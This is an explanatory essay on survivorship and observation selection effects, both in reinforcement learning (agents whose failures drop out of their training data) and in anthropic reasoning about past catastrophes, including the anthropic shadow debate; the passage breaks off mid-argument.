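# Learning from survival: observation selection effects in reinforcement learning and anthropic reasoning

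## Learners, survival and selection effects

Observation selection effects are distortions in evidence that arise because an observer has to be around to collect it. They matter in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, whenever an error can destroy the agent. For example, a delivery robot might cross a weak bridge every morning and record each safe crossing in its memory. If the bridge collapses under the robot, the fall destroys both the robot and its memory. A robot that is still running after a hundred mornings therefore remembers a hundred safe crossings and no collapses.

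A robot that has crossed a bridge safely every day for a hundred days would have the same memories if the bridge were much more dangerous. Suppose the owner sends 1,000 robots across 1,000 identical bridges, one robot per bridge, every day. If each bridge has a 1% chance of collapse per crossing, about 366 robots are still running after a hundred days (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). If the chance is 5%, about six are. Every surviving robot has a flawless history in both cases. Only the number of survivors differs, and a robot that knows only its own past cannot count the others. Data like these, which exclude every history that ended in death, form a survivor's record.

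### The net and the observer

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the method of collecting data reaches only some of the things the data are supposed to describe. The usual illustration is a fishing net. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, credits the example to the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington. A fisherman catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any small ones. If his net samples the fish at random, the catch is good evidence that the pond has few small fish. But if small fish slip through the mesh, the catch would look the same even if the pond held a million of them. The fisherman needs to know something about the net, because catching more fish with it won't help.

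Bostrom's example from finance comes closer to connecting learning with observation selection effects. The best long records of share prices come from the American and British exchanges, partly because wars, revolutions and currency collapses destroyed exchanges elsewhere. An investor who judges shares by the surviving records may overestimate how well shares perform.

An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises because an observation can be made only if an observer is in a position to make it. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, describes it as a correlation between some property of a thing and the observer's existing or being present. The standard example is life on Earth. Anyone who asks how often intelligent life evolves must come from a planet where it did, however rare such planets are, so its evolution here doesn't show that it evolves on most planets like Earth.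 The same effect applies to a planet's past. Researchers use the term "anthropic shadow" for the past catastrophes that no present observer could find in their own planet's history.

A bigger sample of observers doesn't remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey of all the intelligent aliens in the cosmos, who each report that intelligent life evolved on their planet. Their answers are worthless as evidence that life evolves easily, because only planets with intelligent life could reply. He adds that this holds provided we don't know how many aliens answered or don't know how many planets there are. The owner of the robots knows both the number she sent out, 1,000, and the number that come back. She can immediately tell the 1% bridge from the 5% bridge by that count, which she couldn't do from the robots' testimony.

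Francis Bacon told of a man who was shown a temple painting of sailors who had made vows and escaped shipwreck. The man asked where the painter had put those who drowned after their vows. Bostrom considers this a selection effect but not an observational one, since anybody on shore could have noticed that the sailors were missing. His test is whether modeling the case requires a special theory of observation selection effects. An owner who inspects only the robots that return has an ordinary sampling problem, but a robot reasoning from its own memory has a stranger one, because it could never have found itself among the missing.

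The filter cancels the evidence only up to a point. Bostrom grants that the existence of life counts against a hypothesis if the hypothesis makes life so improbable that it would most likely have arisen nowhere. The parallel for the bridge is a fleet of one robot. That robot had about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred days on the 1% bridge and about a 0.6% chance on the 5% bridge. An onlooker could plainly treat its survival as evidence for the better bridge, but it is disputed whether the robot itself may do so.

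### How the robot learns

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the situation the agent is in, here "at the bridge in the morning". A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the simplest policy for the robot is to cross every day. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step, here 1 for a delivery and 0 for anything else.

The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the discounted sum of its future rewards:

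R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a parcel delivered today. On a bridge that never fails, the robot's return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The *value* of a state, written V(s), is the return the agent can expect from it under a given policy. The agent receives rewards from the environment and has to estimate values from experience.

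Reinforcement learning can represent death as a *terminal state*, which ends an episode. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) defines it as a state after which the agent obtains no further reward and makes no further transitions. One can picture it as a state in which every action leads back to the same state with a reward of 0, so its value is always 0. A wreck at the bottom of the river fits this definition quite well, and so does the end of a won game of chess. Death is therefore not bad by definition, but only because the robot would otherwise have kept receiving reward.

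The robot could wait until the end of its life and add up what it earned, but that is an awkward plan for an agent that dies. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after every step instead. It uses the *prediction error*, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then adds a fraction α of the prediction error δ to its estimate, so the new V(s) is V(s) + αδ. Suppose the robot's estimate for a morning at the bridge is 5 and α is 0.1. The bridge holds, the robot receives a reward of 1, and the next state is another morning at the bridge, also valued at 5. The prediction error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5, so the estimate rises to 5.05.

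If the bridge had collapsed, the reward would have been 0 and the next state terminal, with value 0. The prediction error would have been 0 + 0 − 5 = −5, and the estimate would have dropped to 4.5. A single collapse should therefore undo the learning from ten safe crossings at this point. The robot never makes that update, only the upward ones, which continue until the estimate reaches 10, where the error for a safe crossing is zero. The correct value is lower, because if the bridge fails with probability p, the value V of crossing every day satisfies V = (1 − p)(1 + 0.9V). Solving for V gives the true values below.

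| Chance of collapse per crossing | Robots left of 1,000 after 100 days | Collapses in a survivor's memory | True value | Value a survivor's estimate approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 366 | 0 | 9.08 | 10 |
| 5% | 6 | 0 | 6.55 | 10 |

The prediction-error formula gives the right update for a collapse, but the bridge robot carries its learning program inside its body, so no program is left to apply the update after the fall. In simulation, the program usually survives. In one textbook exercise, an agent walks across a grid beside a cliff. A step over the edge gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start, so the learning program keeps running after every fall and learns from it.

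A program can mishandle a failure even when the failure is in its data. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the value of zero for terminal states as an assumption, which designers make because the agent cannot properly learn a value for what comes after the end. It also notes that some implementations omit this special case, since a value function returns a number for a terminal state as it does for any other. If that number were 5 for the wrecked robot, the collapse would produce an error of 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 instead of −5, and the resulting correction would be only a tenth as large.

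### One person or ten

The strength of the bridge affects how many robots survive to estimate it. Philosophers have studied this feature in a simpler case, where somebody tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and ten people if it lands tails. You know this setup and that you exist, but you have no other information about which person you are. Two rules give different answers for how confident you should be that the coin landed heads.

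The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the set of observers among whom you count yourself. Somebody exists and finds that they exist whichever way the coin landed, so finding that you exist isn't evidence for heads or tails. Since the coin is fair, your credence, or degree of belief, in heads stays at 1/2.

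The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is the rule that you should treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. You weight the probability of each outcome by the number of people it creates, which gives ½ × 1 for heads and ½ × 10 for tails. Your credence is then 1/11 (about 9%) in heads and 10/11 (about 91%) in tails. *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* uses the same coin and argues that tails is ten times likelier to have created you because it creates ten times as many people.

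SSA and SIA still give different probabilities after you learn more. Suppose the people wake in numbered rooms, with room 1 occupied on either outcome and rooms 2 to 10 only on tails, and you discover that you are in room 1. You were certain to be there on heads but had only a one in ten chance on tails. The discovery therefore raises your probability of heads from 1/2 to 10/11 under SSA, and from 1/11 to 1/2 under SIA. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a smaller version in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, where one or two bearded men in dark rooms later see the colour of their beards. He accepts SSA there as a working assumption and rejects SIA.

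Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, traces much of the disagreement to an unstated assumption about how the observer is selected. For example, a full prison might have one block of two cells and one block of six. A prisoner who learns that he is in cell number 2 should give each block a probability of 1/2, because each block has one such cell. If a warden instead picks a block at random, then picks a random cell inside it, and that cell turns out to be number 2, the probability that he picked the small block is 3/4. The cells and the information are the same in both cases, and only the order of selection differs. The prisoner's answer follows the pattern of SIA's answer for room 1, and the warden's follows the pattern of SSA's.

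SSA's answer can also depend on who belongs in the reference class. Suppose heads creates one person and nine chimpanzees, and tails creates ten people. If chimpanzees don't count, SSA gives heads 1/2 as before. If they do, you had a one-in-ten chance of finding yourself human on heads and were certain to on tails, so your credence in heads falls to 1/11. Bostrom observes in *Observation Selection Theory* that the choice of class seems to matter exactly when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true. The bridge is such a case, so applying SSA to it requires deciding whether the robots in the river count.

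### What to believe and what to do

On its hundred-and-first morning, the robot has to work out what a survivor should believe about the danger and what it should do. Answering the first question does not always settle the second. Suppose the coin from the earlier example is slightly biased and lands heads 51% of the time. Everybody created must guess how it landed, and since they all have the same information, they all guess alike. If the aim is for as many people as possible to guess correctly, they should say tails, which gives 4.9 correct guessers on average against 0.51 for heads. If the aim is for the shared guess to have the best chance of being right, they should say heads. The right answer depends on whether one counts people or worlds, even though the facts are the same in both cases. Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which starts from problems like this one, is a way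 to find the right decision without first assigning a credence.

The robot's choice depends on the value of a delivery, the cost of losing the robot, and when one judges the choice. Suppose the robot crosses the bridge every day, with a 1% risk of falling each time. A robot that survives a hundred days has recorded a hundred deliveries. But before the first crossing, its owner should have expected only about 63 deliveries per robot, because that average includes the robots that fall.

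## Finding where the failures drop out of the data

The records of the robots that fell were lost, but not every death removes data. You can check a particular learner by following one episode (a single run from start to finish) that ends in death and seeing whether its record reaches the learner.

Missing records create a selection effect only when the chance of losing a record depends on how the episode went, and the learner's estimate is then biased. If a faulty disk wipes one episode in ten at random, the learner has fewer episodes, but their average return is still about right.

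### Who holds the data and what is missing

**A simulator that logs every death.** As in the cliff exercise, the learning program keeps running after the agent dies, so it records a fatal step like any other. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that works this way. Its environments send a "termination" signal when the agent reaches a state that ends the episode, through success or failure. The programmer has every episode, so ordinary training in simulation need not have a selection effect, however often the agent dies.

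Even when the log records a failure, a learning algorithm can discard that information. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a method that learns which goals an agent can reach from where it went next. The method uses only the places the agent reached before failing and rescales their weights to total one. A run that crashes just after reaching the goal can then count for as much as a long, stable one. Since the log still contains the crash, a better algorithm can restore what this method leaves out.

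**A dataset from which somebody removed the failures.** Here the compiler saw the failures and the learner never will. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, reports that most robot-learning datasets lean strongly towards successful demonstrations and that researchers frequently discard failed runs. An exception shows how much this can hide. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, released 3,118 attempts by seven trained policies at 12 tabletop tasks, and 73% of the attempts were failures. On one task, clipping a cable, all 270 attempts failed. If they had kept only the successes, the data for that task would have consisted of 50 human demonstrations, every one of them successful. (No robot died in these failures, but deleting them would have had the same effect on the data.)

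Whoever compiled the data may have left out failures only to save money. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) survey ways to cut the cost of the attempts a language model learns from, including choosing which attempts to use, in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They warn that changing how the attempts are generated can change the training signal.

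**One agent that learns in the world and can die** may lose the record of its own death. The robot on the bridge stores its own data, so the record of a fatal fall is lost with it. Nobody removed that record, so there is no one who compiled the data to ask about it. But the owner could run the learning program on a server and have the robot transmit every step. A fall would then be logged like any death in the simulator, although she would still lose the robot. Deaths on a real bridge can therefore stay in the data if the learning program runs somewhere that survives the fall.

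**In some cases, only the surviving learners in a group are examined.** The examiner has no records for the rest. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the textbook example of damaged aircraft, where engineers can study only the damage that still let a plane return. The air force knows how many planes took off, so it can count the missing ones even if it can't inspect them.

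When a species studies its own past, the missing records are those of catastrophes in the anthropic shadow, which would have left no one to study them. We have no list of the planets that started out like ours, and no outside observer kept records of them. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) reports that several authors see a bias here analogous to survivorship bias, and he argues against that claim. The histories are unobservable, but whether that should change anyone's estimate of the danger is a separate question.

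### What a survivor can estimate

Let G be the return, and let E stand for the average over all the ways things could go. Then:

E[G] = P(survive) E[G | survive] + P(die) E[G | die]

A survivor can estimate E[G | survive], the average return among histories like its own, but it has no examples from which to estimate E[G | die]. It also can't estimate P(survive) from its records, because they contain only survivors. An outsider who counts the agents can estimate P(survive) and P(die), but estimating E[G | die] requires the records of the agents that died.

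A constructed example shows the size of the error. In every round, an agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9, and otherwise kills the agent and gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.95.

An agent that always plays safe receives 1 and then faces the same situation again, so its value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.95V. That gives V = 1/0.05 = 20.

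For an agent that always plays risky, we can apply the identity to a single round. If it survives, it receives 2 and goes on to another round, so E[G | survive] = 2 + 0.95V. If it dies, it receives nothing, then or later, so E[G | die] = 0. Therefore:

V = 0.9 × (2 + 0.95V) + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 + 0.855V

Moving the V terms to one side gives 0.145V = 1.8, so V is about 12.4, which makes risky play worth less than two thirds as much as safe play.

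If a learner averages only over survivors, every risky action in its data gave a reward of 2 and led to another round. The learner solves V = 2 + 0.95V and gets V = 2/0.05 = 40, so it estimates that risky play is worth twice as much as safe play.

The error comes entirely from giving the surviving term a weight of 1 instead of 0.9. Leaving out P(die) E[G | die] has no effect, because death brings no reward and the term is zero. Using the wrong weight only once would be fairly harmless. A learner that ignored the danger in the present round, but valued later rounds correctly, would get 2 + 0.95 × 12.4 = 13.8 and would still play safe. The estimate reaches 40 because the learner repeats the mistake in every future round.

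Survival mass, the discounted share of future time in which the agent is still alive, gives the same correction. For risky play it is 0.05 × 0.9/(1 − 0.855), or about 31%, and 31% of 40 is 12.4.

The same arithmetic makes the top earners in a group bad role models. If 500 agents play safe for ten rounds and another 500 play risky, all of the safe players survive with total rewards of 10 each, and about 174 of the risky players survive with 20 each. Somebody who studies the survivors to learn how to earn more will find that the top 174 all took risks, but will miss the 326 who died taking the same risks.

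A gap in the data doesn't always hurt, though. In one task in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained *offline* learners, which learn from a fixed dataset without acting, to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. In different trials, they set the rewards to zero, replaced them with random numbers or reversed their sign. They also removed the steps that ended episodes from the data for these trials. Some of the resulting policies still hopped well, and stayed upright longer than the policy that had collected the data.

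In their explanation, the algorithms were pessimistic, meaning they penalised actions that led to situations the data didn't cover. Falls had also cut the bad runs short, so the long runs in the data tended to be good ones. A learner that only avoided unfamiliar situations therefore learned to stay upright. With more varied data, training on the wrong rewards generally gave worse results than training on the true ones.

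I don't think this kind of pessimism would help the learner in the constructed example. The survivors took the risky action many times from the same situation and received a reward of 2 every time, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions wouldn't affect it.

### Deaths and stopped recordings

A record can also end without the agent failing, because the experimenter ran out of time. Statisticians call such a record *right-censored*, which *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) defines as one whose observed survival time is less than or equal to the true one. Gymnasium calls this kind of stop *truncation*, as opposed to *termination*. A terminal state has a value of 0, but after a truncation the agent could have kept collecting reward, so the learner should add an estimate of the final state's value.

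Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that this matters in practice. They trained an agent on the one-legged hopping task in episodes of only 200 steps. When the agent treated each time limit as an interruption, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. But if the task ends at the limit, the agent should know how much time is left and plan for the end. An agent trained that way on the same task learned to throw itself forward in the last moments and fall over.

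Both kinds of confusion can occur in the constructed example. If the data record a death as a time limit, the fatal round pays 0, but the learner still adds the value of continuing. It then solves V = 0.9 × (2 + 0.95V) + 0.1 × 0.95V, which gives V = 36.

| What the data do with a death | Estimated value of risky play | Estimated value of safe play |
|---|---|---|
| Record it as a death | 12.4 | 20 |
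| Record it as a time limit | 36 | 20 |
| Leave it out | 40 | 20 |

A mislabelled death is therefore almost as misleading as a missing one.

The opposite mistake also makes the learner favour risk. Suppose every recording stops after ten rounds, and the learner treats the stop as the end of all reward. It values safe play at 8.0 and risky play at 9.8, so it prefers the risky action even though every death is in its data. Dying early forfeits little reward if everything ends after ten rounds anyway. The preference would be correct in a game that really lasted ten rounds.

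This problem occurs in real datasets. In Selvaraj and colleagues' robot-arm data, every episode ends with a "done" marker, but on a failed attempt it means only that the operator stopped the arm. Selvaraj and colleagues warn that this matters for offline reinforcement learning.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other agents, describes a worse case. One agent's faulty set-up led health checks to cancel 224 of its 455 trials. The agent then trained a model on 72 recorded attempts, of which 26 were cancelled trials labelled with zero reward. After training, the model solved 9 software tasks, down from 33 before. The training had other serious faults, including missing tool outputs, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the labels.

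Researchers also handle the unseen time after a stop differently. *ChronoSRL* (2026), where the awaited event is reaching a goal rather than dying, treats those steps as unobserved and leaves them out of part of its training. Li, Duan and colleagues count an agent as having survived if the recording stops before any failure. They sample a future moment for each state, using a discount factor of 0.99. For a state 100 steps before the limit, that moment falls beyond the recording about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and they count it as survival even though nobody observed the outcome.

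### Checks that reveal the gap

Comparing the number of episodes started with the number kept shows how many were dropped. For their benchmark, Selvaraj and colleagues planned 30 attempts for each of seven policies on each of 12 tasks, or 2,520 in all. The released data contain 2,518 benchmark attempts, and they say they excluded two because of incorrect resets. This check isn't possible when a dataset gives only the number of episodes it contains.

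Records should be counted separately for each action or policy. In the constructed example, 100 rounds of safe play leave 100 records and 100 rounds of risky play leave about 90. The gap is a warning, but the ten missing records could be deaths or disk errors. If they are all deaths, risky play is worth 12.4, and if none are, it is worth 40. Safe play is worth 20, so the two actions are equally good when the chance p of surviving a risky round satisfies p × (2 + 0.95 × 20) = 20, which gives p = 20/21. Risky play is therefore the worse choice if roughly half or more of the missing records are deaths, so someone needs to find out what happened to them.

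**Comparing predicted with actual lifetimes can reveal missing failures.** The learner's value of 40 for risky play implies that no agent dies, but about 65% of the agents that start playing risky are dead within ten rounds. A success rate can hide such deaths, because a robot that reaches the goal and immediately falls over still counts as a success. Li, Duan and colleagues therefore also report how long their robots survived and how long they spent at the goal.

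If agents start at different times, counting only those with known ten-round outcomes makes deaths look too common, so a correct forecast will seem to have underestimated the danger. This happens because an agent that started three rounds ago has a known outcome only if it has already died. Lehmann found this effect in forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus. Only 35 of 2,018 events had a scheduled resolution date still in the future, but including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. His remedy is to count only cases whose full follow-up period has passed, which here means agents that started at least ten rounds ago, dead or alive.

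**Running fresh agents and recording every outcome** is the most direct check, provided the new agents haven't already passed through the filter. If some robots are sturdier than others, a test on the survivors of an earlier trial will overstate how well a new robot would do. The test also has to be large enough. If a risky action has a 10% chance of destroying an agent, ten agents that each take it once will all survive about 35% of the time, but thirty will all survive only about 4% of the time.

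In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in simulation. They trained one policy to copy only successful trips through a cluttered room, so its data contained no collisions. It collided on 5% of new trips in that room and 31% in a harder one.

Adding the collisions back to the training data didn't help by itself. An offline learner collided in 12.3% of trips across three rooms when trained on successes alone, and in 14.8% when the researchers mixed in the collisions. The rate fell to 10.9% when they used collisions to estimate values but drew the policy's actions only from successes. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. The best version also used fewer collisions. Collision data made up a tenth of the full dataset but only 1.5% of each value-learning batch, so the comparison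 doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

All three checks need somebody who outlives the agent, or at least a second agent, so a robot that has only its own memory can't run them, and neither can a species that lives on only one planet.

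## Estimating danger from a history that had to be survived

Craters and layers of ash record past asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions on Earth. To estimate how often giant volcanoes erupt, a geologist can count the eruptions in this record and divide by the time it covers. The anthropic shadow casts doubt on this method because nobody could find evidence of an eruption that had killed everyone. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the count too low.

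### How survival thins the record

The best-known argument that the count is too low comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. They begin with one possible catastrophe in one stretch of the past. P is the chance that it happens, and Q is the chance that humans survive if it does. Their example is an eruption like that of Toba, an Indonesian supervolcano, about 74,000 years ago. They suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years of human evolution (P = 0.5) and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1).

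Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a volcano. The volcano never erupts on 500 of them, and people still live there. It erupts on the other 500, and people survive on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with people who can study the rocks, and they find signs of an eruption on 50, or one in 11. They might conclude that the chance of an eruption was about 9%, when it was actually 50%.

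Ćirković and colleagues get the same figure from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If the evidence is that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe is in our past is:

P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

They measure the error with an *overconfidence parameter*, η, which is the true chance divided by this probability:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q = 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5

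They take this to mean that the eruption is really 5.5 times as likely as we would first estimate.

η also equals P + (1 − P)/Q, so it grows without limit as Q approaches 0. With P still at 0.5, η is 50.5 if humans have a 1% chance of surviving an eruption, and 500.5 if they have a 0.1% chance. If nobody can survive one, the 500 planets that still have people have never had an eruption, and η is infinite. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

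An infinite η doesn't mean the danger was large. Survivors count zero eruptions whether the true chance was one in two or one in a trillion, so η is infinite in both cases and can't be used to measure how much danger is missing from the record.

The argument also applies only to hazards that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors, that we understand poorly, and whose frequency we estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit well, but asteroids fit less well because astronomers can count the ones in orbit now, and Earth's past luck doesn't affect that count. The same goes for a collision with a passing star, whose probability we can estimate from nearby stars.

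### Evidence that doesn't depend on our luck

The same problem had come up in particle physics five years earlier. Some physicists had asked whether an accelerator could set off *vacuum decay*, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Hut and Rees had offered reassurance in 1983 by pointing out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody could have observed any other outcome.

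Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accept that objection and look for a way around it. For most of the disasters they consider, they can use evidence from objects whose destruction wouldn't have harmed us. For example, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years. Vacuum decay would kill anyone who could observe it, so for that they use the date when Earth formed instead.

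Suppose a region of space survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the typical time between sterilising events. If τ is one billion years, a region is about 55 times as likely to last five billion years as nine billion. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early. But Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if sterilising events were that frequent. Combining this date with an estimate of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and more than 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They don't need to know how long observers take to evolve, because that delay lowers every planet's chance of survival by the same factor.

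Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use survival itself as their evidence and then test how far selection could distort it. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, a species would have roughly a one in a million chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 87,000 per year, it would have about one chance in ten. They therefore regard the higher rate as almost ruled out and think the true rate is probably below the lower one. (The bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so they don't apply to nuclear weapons.)

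A species can't study its own past until it has developed something like language, writing or science. If this takes a long time, the species will find a long past behind it, however dangerous that past was, which could distort its estimate of the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this development in four ways. If it has the same chance of happening every year, selection weakens their bounds by a factor of less than two, however small that chance is.

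Observers in a dangerous world tend to have short histories. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years, while the step takes a million years on average. A few species will still take it before they die out, but nearly all of them will have taken it early, so they will look back on only about 1,000 years. A species that looks back on 200,000 years therefore still has good evidence against such a high extinction rate.

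In their analysis, the evidence disappears only when early observers are practically impossible. If the step always took exactly 200,000 years, every observer would find at least that much history, whatever the extinction rate. They think this is implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, a species' chance of lasting 200,000 years is e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone willing to believe in such luck should also allow some chance that observers appear early. They also point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

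Their definition of an observer doesn't require consciousness. Any machine whose ability to estimate a danger depended on how great the danger was, such as the robot on the bridge, would have to allow for the same bias.

### Jack, Jill and the dog

Thomas thinks that neither the correction nor the workaround is necessary. His example, *Supervolcano*, extends the eruption model to many generations. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to the nth generation, where n is large, and knows Q but not P. He studies the rocks and finds that eruptions occurred before a fraction f of the generations so far, and that life survived all of them. Thomas argues that Jack should become confident that P is close to f, just as he would estimate the bias of a coin from a long run of flips.

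He reaches this conclusion through two cases with fewer strange features. In *Barking Dog*, Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time his dog sees heads, she barks with a known probability of 1 − q. She never barks during these flips. Jacob has already counted the heads, and if there were h of them, the chance of silence was q^h whatever the coin's bias. The silence therefore gives him no further evidence about the coin, and he should go by the frequency of heads.

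In *The Martians*, eruptions on Earth replace heads and fatal eruptions replace barks. Jill lives on Mars, where no volcano threatens anybody. She learns from Earth's history that life there has survived. Thomas says she should reason as Jacob did and conclude that P is close to f. Jill is like the robots' owner in one respect, since she would still be around to notice if life on Earth had died out.

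Jill could have had a different record of eruptions as evidence, but Jack could not, because he would not have survived to see it. The dispute is about whether this matters. Thomas thinks it doesn't, because a person's beliefs should depend on the evidence they actually have. Thomas lets Jack and Jill share everything they know about the universe, including the record of eruptions and the fact that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill the nth Martian. The main thing Jack then knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". For that to change his estimate of P, it would have to be more likely on some values of P than on others. Thomas sees no reason why it should be, since whatever P is, the shared evidence leaves exactly two people Jack could be.

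This conflicts with the fishing net example, in which the fisherman learned nothing from his catch because small fish couldn't have stayed in the net. Thomas replies with an example about diet. A researcher looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing, because he only looked for people who were still alive. Suppose instead that he had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten reached a hundred. Their survival would be good evidence for the diet, even though no centenarian could have died of a heart attack at fifty. Thomas thinks Jack's survival is evidence of this kind.

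### What the factor of 5.5 means

Thomas argues that survival affects Jack's estimate of P in two ways that cancel out, and that believers in the shadow have noticed only the first. First, survivors tend to have seen fewer eruptions than average, so if Jack knows that life has survived, a given number of eruptions suggests a higher P than it otherwise would. Second, survival is itself evidence that P is low.

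In the original example, Q is 0.1 and Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods, so f = 1/11. He wants to compare the hypothesis that P is 1/11, matching the frequency in his record, with the hypothesis that P is 1/2, which is 5.5 times as high.

| What happens | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 periods | 39.1% | 0.14% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
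| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 38.6% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Life survives with one eruption | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |
| A harmless coin lands heads once in 11 flips | 38.6% | 0.54% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72, the same number Jack would have got from a coin that couldn't kill him. The danger multiplies the probability of his history by 0.1 under both hypotheses, because that history includes one eruption, which life had a 10% chance of surviving.

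If P is 1/2 and Q is 0.1, survivors do find 5.5 times too few eruptions, on average one in every 11 periods. But Jack doesn't know P. He knows that he has found one eruption in 11 periods, and it doesn't follow that he should multiply his estimate by 5.5.

We can check this by counting outcomes across a million worlds, half with P = 1/2 and half with P = 1/11. After 11 periods, only about 700 of the dangerous worlds still have life, compared with about 195,500 of the safer ones. About 270 of the surviving dangerous worlds and 19,300 of the surviving safer ones have had exactly one eruption. Somebody in a world with Jack's record is therefore in a safer one about 99% of the time.

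Thomas compares the mistake to *base-rate neglect*, where people interpret a medical test without asking how likely the disease was beforehand. If Jack already knew that life had survived, one eruption in 11 periods would push him towards P = 1/2, but knowing about survival should already have given him a strong belief that P was low.

It may seem suspicious that two separate effects cancel so neatly. They do because survival depends on P only through the number of eruptions. Once Jack has counted those, P makes no further difference to whether any of them were fatal. The formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters has the same property. They suppose that there are N occasions for a disaster, each with probability α, and that each disaster is lethal with probability β. The probability that observers exist and have seen k disasters is then:

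C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k occasions out of N. Everything before the multiplication sign is the formula for k heads in N flips of a coin, and the factor for survival, (1 − β)^k, doesn't contain α. Someone whose prior beliefs about α and β are independent therefore learns the same about α as they would about a coin's chance of heads from k heads in N flips. This means the model used by Ćirković and colleagues already implied Thomas's result. For two disasters in four occasions, a case they plot, a uniform prior makes 1/2 the most likely value of α, with no upward correction.

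Thomas makes the same objection to the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans became observers, then ask what 200,000 years of survival adds. Thomas argues that they should count both facts as evidence, that humans have lasted 200,000 years and that they became observers within that time. The probability of both is e^(−μt), where μ is the yearly extinction rate and t is 200,000 years, multiplied by the chance of becoming observers within t years if the species lasts that long. That chance doesn't depend on μ, so it doesn't affect how the evidence weighs between extinction rates. The original bounds therefore hold in all four models, even if the step to observerhood takes a fixed time.

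For vacuum decay, Thomas uses the fact that nothing has destroyed our region of space in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. With the same 5% cut-off, this gives a τ of at least 4.5 billion years, compared with 2.5 billion from the date of Earth's formation. If he is right, Tegmark and Bostrom's method is still valid but gives a weaker bound, because it leaves out the evidence from survival. It would still be useful to someone who doubts that survival counts as evidence.

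### Can you learn from the fact that you exist?

Someone might object that nobody ever observes their own non-existence, so a survivor should treat survival as certain from the start and consider only the rest of the record. The first row of the table would then be excluded, and one eruption in 11 periods really would favour P = 1/2.

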